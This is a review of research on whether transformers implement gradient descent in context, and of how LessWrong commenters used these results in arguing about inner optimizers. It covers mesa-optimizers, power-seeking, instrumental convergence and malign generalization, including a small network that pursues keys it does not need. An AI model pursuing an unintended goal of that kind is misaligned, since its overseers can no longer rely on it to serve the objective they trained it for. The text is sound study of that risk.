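Two papers from 2026 point to different algorithms. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* extends the direct least-squares formula from *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* to attention restricted to earlier positions. The trained model used the extended formula mainly when training penalized the absolute size of the weights, for reasons that are not yet clear. For logistic regression, which predicts one of two categories, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proves that a one-layer transformer learns gradient descent with steps of standardized length.

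*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) first trained a model to write out the successive steps of gradient descent, then trained it further on the true regression weights. The further training shifted the model from gradient descent to an approximation of the heavy-ball method, which speeds up gradient descent by carrying over part of each step into the next. The paper proves this by analyzing the algorithm the trained model implements. The iterations are explicit, but they run over many forward passes, not within one.

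### Models trained to predict the next item

The regression models were all trained on prompts made of examples and a query, so their training task required learning from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a task closer to language modelling. They generated each sequence by repeatedly multiplying the previous item by a matrix and adding noise, and drew a new matrix for every sequence. They trained the model only to predict the next item. To do this well, it must estimate the matrix from the items so far, which is a regression problem with each item as the input and the following item as the target.

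A single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly, this time from learned starting weights instead of zero. In deeper linear models, the weights were so regular that the researchers could replace each attention head's 3,200 parameters with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. However, they found the resulting expression hard to interpret and could not connect it exactly to the multi-layer algorithm they had constructed. That algorithm first transforms the inputs over many layers, much as GD++ does, and then takes a single gradient step. Using probes, they could decode both the transformed inputs and the next item increasingly well in later layers, as expected if the models use this algorithm.

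For standard transformers, the evidence came from probes and matching performance. A seven-layer model's error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the constructed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the transformer, so the match is stronger evidence than a direct fit would be. With high-dimensional inputs, they could also replace any softmax layer after the first with a linear one and lose little accuracy. The first layer instead copied neighbouring items together.

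Because this copying joins every neighbouring pair, it should cause errors on ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and values alternate. Each value would be linked to its own input and also to the unrelated input that follows it. The researchers tested the models on such prompts, which they had never seen in training. As expected, the error rose briefly before falling with more examples, and it stayed above the best achievable level. Least squares applied to the same wrongly paired data made a similar error. Since training had not rewarded this mistake, it supports the proposed mechanism better than another accurate prediction would.

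Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues call the learned process a mesa-optimizer and describe their models as a "concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs". They mean that training produced a process that reduces squared error on the sequence so far. The weights establish this for the one-layer linear models. For deep linear models, the weights establish a compact algorithm, but its interpretation depends on the probes. The iterative process in standard transformers is still only inferred from several kinds of indirect evidence.

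### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, express the effect of a prompt as a change to the network's weights. Let a be the output of an attention layer at the query when the examples are absent, and a′ its output when they are present. The next part of the network multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. If a is not zero, one can remove the examples and get exactly the same result by adding to W the matrix

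ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW times a is W(a′ − a). In a trained ten-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues confirmed that the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

The result restates what an attention layer computes and does not identify a learned algorithm. It holds for any weights, including a network's random weights before training, and for other layers that take in context. The network never computes ΔW, which differs for each query. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes, as the prompt grows, in the form of gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of additions to W can take this form with a suitable loss at each step.

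The loss becomes squared error on the examples only for particular weights. Dherin and colleagues use linear attention and hand-picked weights to recover von Oswald and colleagues' single gradient step, which again shows only that a transformer could take such a step. Their one piece of evidence about trained models is that the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes that ordinary training on the same examples would make. This similarity is an experimental finding, so unlike the algebra, it could have turned out otherwise.

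## How the results were used for and against inner optimizers

People debating inner optimizers seldom mention Garg and colleagues by name. Most who argued from function learning cited von Oswald and colleagues, whose single attention layer had learned to take one step of gradient descent. Much of the argument took place in comments on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use.

### Whether training favours internal optimization

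Von Oswald and colleagues used the safety literature's term in their abstract, writing that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". A LessWrong post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, summarized their results. A commenter called davidad thought readers might miss the main point, that this was "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

Another commenter defended davidad's wording by citing the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Gradient descent is an optimization algorithm, and training had produced networks that apply it to squared error. The same commenter denied that this was direct evidence of power-seeking agents inside transformers, except to people who had dismissed such agents because they thought networks were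 "basically incapable of implementing any optimizer whatsoever".

Commenters in the thread settled on a narrower version of davidad's claim. Sceptics had argued that training would probably not produce an internal optimization algorithm, because it would be inefficient or because the inductive biases would favour something else. According to one commenter, the results neutralize this argument, but only for a very simple network, since one gradient step is probably the best update that a single linear layer can make. Von Oswald replied in the thread and agreed that his team had worked out the mechanism only for attention-only transformers on simple problems. He was still looking for a way to test the idea in pretrained models.

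The commenter abhayesian argued that the experiments in Garg et al., and similar ones, were "sufficient behavioral evidence" that transformers implement something close to gradient descent. Garg et al.'s model matched a network trained by gradient descent, performed fairly well on unfamiliar inputs, and was too accurate to be relying on memorization or nearby examples.

These are good reasons to think the model learns from its prompt, but they don't show that it uses gradient descent. Any accurate approximation to the Bayesian predictor would perform equally well, and the model performed poorly on rescaled inputs.

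abhayesian also pointed to mechanism. Akyürek and colleagues' probes could read the regression weights more accurately from later layers, which suggested that the transformer refines an estimate as it goes. Blaine, who wrote the LessWrong post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, rejected a similar inference about language models. Researchers had trained a separate probe on each layer of a language model to predict the next word, and later layers gave better predictions. Blaine replied that this would happen in any network whose layers build useful features on top of earlier ones. An image classifier detects lines, then curves, then faces, and faces reveal more about the class than lines do. Better evidence of iteration would be a single probe that worked at every layer, because the network would then be updating one consistent representation of its answer. In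 practice, moving a probe to another layer made its predictions slightly worse, and the loss tended to grow with the distance between the layers. Blaine found this suggestive but not compelling.

### Whether the models represent an objective

nostalgebraist, another commenter on davidad's thread, objected that the networks have no explicitly represented objective. One kind of program takes any function and computes its derivative. Another computes one fixed formula, which happens to be the derivative of some function. nostalgebraist put von Oswald and colleagues' transformers in the second group, because nobody could point them at a different loss without rebuilding them.

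The arithmetic of a single step supports this. Starting from zero weights, a gradient step on squared error adds a multiple of yᵢxᵢ for each example. A step on absolute error would add the same multiple of sign(yᵢ)xᵢ, so an example with yᵢ = 10 would count no more than one with yᵢ = 1. A linear attention layer can multiply yᵢ by a constant but cannot take its sign, so no setting of its weights produces the absolute-error step. The layer also computes only the step that reduces squared error, not the error, so it has no stored score that an experimenter could replace.

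nostalgebraist thought that calling such a network an optimizer was "vacuous" unless optimizers were required to be retargetable, because for any program, one can invent a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does. nostalgebraist accepted that the transformers implement gradient descent on squared error, as long as this didn't mean that they contain a general gradient descent procedure with squared error plugged in. If language models work out from the prompt which objective to pursue, the result cannot explain how.

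The post's author found the retargetable definition sensible and added a link to nostalgebraist's comment, but was unsure where to draw the line. A circuit in a transformer might switch between three measures of error depending on the prompt, or it might switch only if a researcher changed one parameter inside the network. If the researcher had to change half of the circuit, it might be fairer to say that a new circuit had replaced the old one. The author suspected there is no clear cutoff, as with other alignment terms such as "agent".

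The boundary is vague, but the one-layer model clearly falls on the far side of it, because no change of weights will give it another loss. New examples in the prompt change which linear function has the lowest squared error, and the same step moves towards that function. The prompt therefore changes the solution but not the criterion, whereas an inner optimizer with an unintended goal would be dangerous because of its criterion.

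Other researchers think the 2019 definition is too narrow to cover the systems that matter. Humans might not meet it, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective that the rest then maximizes. A small network that runs no search can still end up with the wrong goal. In a simple game with chests and keys, such a network can learn to head for the nearest key whether or not it needs one, and it then behaves just like an agent that values keys. These researchers would rather study "malign generalization", in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong thing. On this view, proof either way about whether transformers run internal optimization should do little to change how worried people are.

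### Objectives that concern the world

davidad's claim met another objection in the same thread: what a system optimizes matters more than whether it optimizes. The usual worries about optimizers include instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power. These worries apply to consequentialist objectives. They do not apply to a program that finds the x with the lowest value of (x² − 2)², however well it searches. "Most functions are perfectly safe to optimize," the objector wrote.

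The commenter who had defended davidad's wording replied that an optimizer need not be a power-seeking agent, because if it had to be, the training process that adjusts a network's weights would not be an optimizer either. The objector accepted that these systems are optimizers in the technical sense, but thought this sense misses most of the danger. The objector also considered training on a fixed dataset unlikely to be dangerous by itself, because nothing in it evaluates what different policies would do in the real world.

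One commenter then conceded that the optimizers found so far are not consequentialist, since they optimize only how well an internal model fits the data in the prompt. The results do not affect the argument that training favours these harmless optimizers over ones that care about the world. The commenter predicted that someone would find consequentialist inner optimizers in Decision Transformers, which are transformers trained to choose actions, but knew of no such finding at the time.

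The experiments also show no conflict between the inner objective and the training objective. Training minimises squared error on the query, and the proposed inner process reduces squared error on the examples. Fitting the examples helps predict the query, so both objectives lead to the same answer on ordinary prompts. The closest thing to a conflict is the mistake that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues provoked in their next-item models, which kept fitting unrelated neighbouring pairs in regression prompts. The models competently pursued the wrong target, but that target was still a fit to numbers in the prompt, and the only harm was a less accurate prediction.

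### From small models to language models

People concerned about AI risk mostly care about large language models, which nobody trains on regression alone. Blaine read von Oswald and colleagues' paper hoping to learn how GPT models learn from a few examples, and found that it did not address the question. A language model that names the capital of Germany after a few similar questions had already learned the answer in training. The examples only indicate that the prompt should continue with a correct answer rather than another question or a joke. A regression prompt has no such ambiguity and contains all the data the model needs. Blaine also stressed that GPT's ability was a by-product of learning to predict words, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' models were trained on exactly the task they later performed.

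Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that the training regime had "forced" in-context learning in the earlier experiments, so they turned to next-item prediction. But predicting the next item in their artificial sequences still amounted to regression. Their experiments show that a model can learn the gradient step without training on pairs of inputs and values, but they don't show that a model trained on text learns it.

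Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim about language models directly. Without the softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt has the same effect as adding a matrix to the weights that would apply without them. This matrix is a sum of products of each example's value vector and key vector. A gradient update to a linear layer is also a sum of such products, with error signals in place of the values. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit finetuning, meaning further training on the examples that leaves the weights unchanged.

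They then compared the two processes in GPT models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, using six datasets for classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each model either received up to 32 examples in its prompt or was fine-tuned on the same examples in the same order, with one gradient step per example that changed only the matrices producing keys and values. The accuracies in the table are averages over the six datasets, and the similarities are cosines, so 1 would mean identical directions.

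| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no examples | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy after finetuning | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy with examples in the prompt | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Errors fixed by finetuning that the prompt also fixed | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Similarity of changes in attention output: prompt and finetuning | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Same measure: prompt and random change | 0.002 | −0.001 |
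| Similarity of attention weights: prompt and model before finetuning | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Same measure: prompt and model after finetuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |

Dai and colleagues considered this strong evidence for their account. Blaine disagreed on almost every point. The algebra applies to any attention layer, so it cannot show that a particular model has learned to optimize, and Dai and colleagues never identified the function whose gradient the meta-gradients are supposed to be. Several of the properties they listed as common to prompting and finetuning, such as the order of the examples, matched by design. Random changes were also too weak a comparison. A random change usually makes a model worse, while prompting and finetuning both make it better, and any two changes that improve a model might resemble each other more than they resemble a random change. The highest similarity of attention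 weights on any dataset was 0.687, but the larger model had exactly the same score on that dataset before finetuning, so finetuning had not brought it any closer.

The accuracies are also evidence against the account. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, finetuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while putting examples in its prompt raised it to 92.7%. Two versions of the same process should not differ by so much. The prompted model also got right 91.8% of the examples that finetuning corrected, but this is slightly below its accuracy on the whole dataset, so it is weak evidence that the two methods agree.

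*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) gives a further reason to distrust the similarity scores. Ordinary gradient descent updates each layer using information from the layers above it, which a layer does not have during a forward pass. The researchers tried a variant that respects this restriction. In most layers, the variant's changes to the attention output were closer to those of in-context learning than ordinary gradient descent's were, although ordinary gradient descent did better on another measure in several middle layers. The two procedures' own updates were only weakly correlated, at about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. If such different procedures can both score well, a moderate score is weak evidence of which one a model uses.

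Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used LLaMa-7B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to test whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. They distinguished the hypothesis that some transformer weights make the two equivalent on a given task from the hypothesis that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on any well-defined task. They argued that the experiments by Garg et al., von Oswald's group and Akyürek's group can support only the first hypothesis, because they trained models specifically for in-context learning.

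One of their arguments is that the constructed weights look nothing like real ones. In a model as wide as LLaMa-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, whereas real language models have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence, because a network could store its vectors in rotated coordinates, which would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

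Their argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Across ten orderings of eight examples, LLaMa-7B's predictions varied more when the examples were in its prompt than when it was finetuned on them, even with methods that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not every gradient-based process. A language model's attention only covers earlier tokens, so with several layers, each example's error would depend only on the examples before it, and the order would matter. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues had noted that stacking gradient steps under this restriction gives a biased and probably slower algorithm.

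Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B between one and eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as finetuning data. They finetuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. They then compared each version's accuracy and the ten words it made most probable. The prompted and finetuned models agreed less on these words than two prompted models did when given the examples in different orders. Finetuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 0.36 to 0.49, and it took 512 examples to reach 0.65 to 0.75, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognize the task and draw on what it has already learned, which was also Blaine's view.

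This is good evidence against Dai and colleagues' idea that a prompt acts like finetuning. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the network contains a small learning process. In von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues' account, the weights that such a process adjusts are part of the network's temporary activity, not its permanent parameters, so finetuning a permanent matrix would not reproduce the process. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model, and they call the equivalence "an open hypothesis".

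A more recent test used prompts with a score for each example. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) proved that self-attention with particular weights can combine examples in proportion to their scores, much as the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. They also found that several large language models shifted their outputs towards the high-scoring examples and attended more strongly to examples with higher scores. A score in the prompt is closer to a replaceable objective than a squared error built into the weights. But a model that only imitates the examples marked as good would behave the same way, so the result does not establish that the models search for high-scoring outputs.

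The other direct appeal to Garg et al. came in a discussion of large models under the LessWrong post *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*. A commenter described transformers as spreading the work of learning over pretraining, then taking a small step of gradient descent on "an abstracted version of the problem" when they run. abhayesian, who had earlier found the behavioural evidence sufficient, doubted that this held beyond toy models, because a shallow transformer without softmax, trained on linear regression, seemed too unlike Llama or GPT-4. The commenter replied with a list of papers that included Garg et al., Akyürek et al., Fu et al. and Dai et al., but admitted not having read many of them. The *'attention ≈ SGD' directory* on gwern.net lists nearly the same papers.

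The list does not resolve abhayesian's doubt. Most of the experimental papers above used small transformers trained on regression. The exception, Dai and colleagues' paper, is the weakest. The papers also reach different conclusions about which algorithm the transformers use.

### Internal loops and the analogy with evolution

The results also affected an argument about whether training produces misaligned AI by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares training with natural selection. Selection favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them desires, such as the desire for sex, that contraception now lets them satisfy without reproducing. Training might likewise give an AI goals that serve the training objective only under training conditions.

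The LessWrong post *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* replies that internal optimizers are easy for natural selection to build but not for training. An optimizer repeatedly proposes options and evaluates them, so it needs a loop. A gene can produce the same protein many times over a lifetime, so a single mutation can start a repeating process. A transformer would have to learn every repetition separately. The author thought gradient descent was unlikely to coordinate so many weights, because it changes each weight in the direction that would help if the others stayed the same.

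This reasoning also challenges an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training favours inner optimizers because they are simple algorithms that compress well. A loop is compact in most programming languages, but not in a transformer.

The author stopped writing after finding a paper that seemed to refute the argument, then posted the draft and admitted the mistake. The post does not name the paper, but commenters discuss the formula for a self-attention update and an appendix with the matrices that turn it into a gradient step, which fits von Oswald and colleagues' 2022 paper. Nobody in the exchange discusses Garg and colleagues' work. One commenter explained that the loop might be easier to learn than the author had supposed, because self-attention is already close to a gradient step and no layer has to learn one from scratch. Another added that if a single step lowers the training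 loss, training will reinforce it even when no other layer takes a similar step.

The author later reinstated the argument after reading a post about the paper. A note at the top now describes the finding as "a weird variant on gradient descent" in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems. The note conflates two results, because the one-layer model learned an ordinary gradient step, while the unusual variant, GD++, appeared in models with more than one step.

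The difference matters because a single step involves no loop. The clearest evidence for GD++ comes from a network that applied the same layer twice, so its designers had supplied the loop. But models with separate weights in each layer also improved their answers from layer to layer, so training can find some forms of repeated improvement. These may be the easiest forms to find, since each step of gradient descent is useful by itself. In a search that compares whole plans, generating options doesn't help until another part of the network can evaluate them.

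Commenters also questioned how much the argument matters. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the network many times, and the author agreed that such a model can propose options, rank them and choose one in words. Another commenter argued that misalignment does not require an inner optimizer, because a network can learn something other than what its trainers intended. The author still doubted that training would produce relentless pursuit of a goal, and thought that a network running gradient descent on a predictive objective sounded much less dangerous than one that maximizes some outcome in the world.
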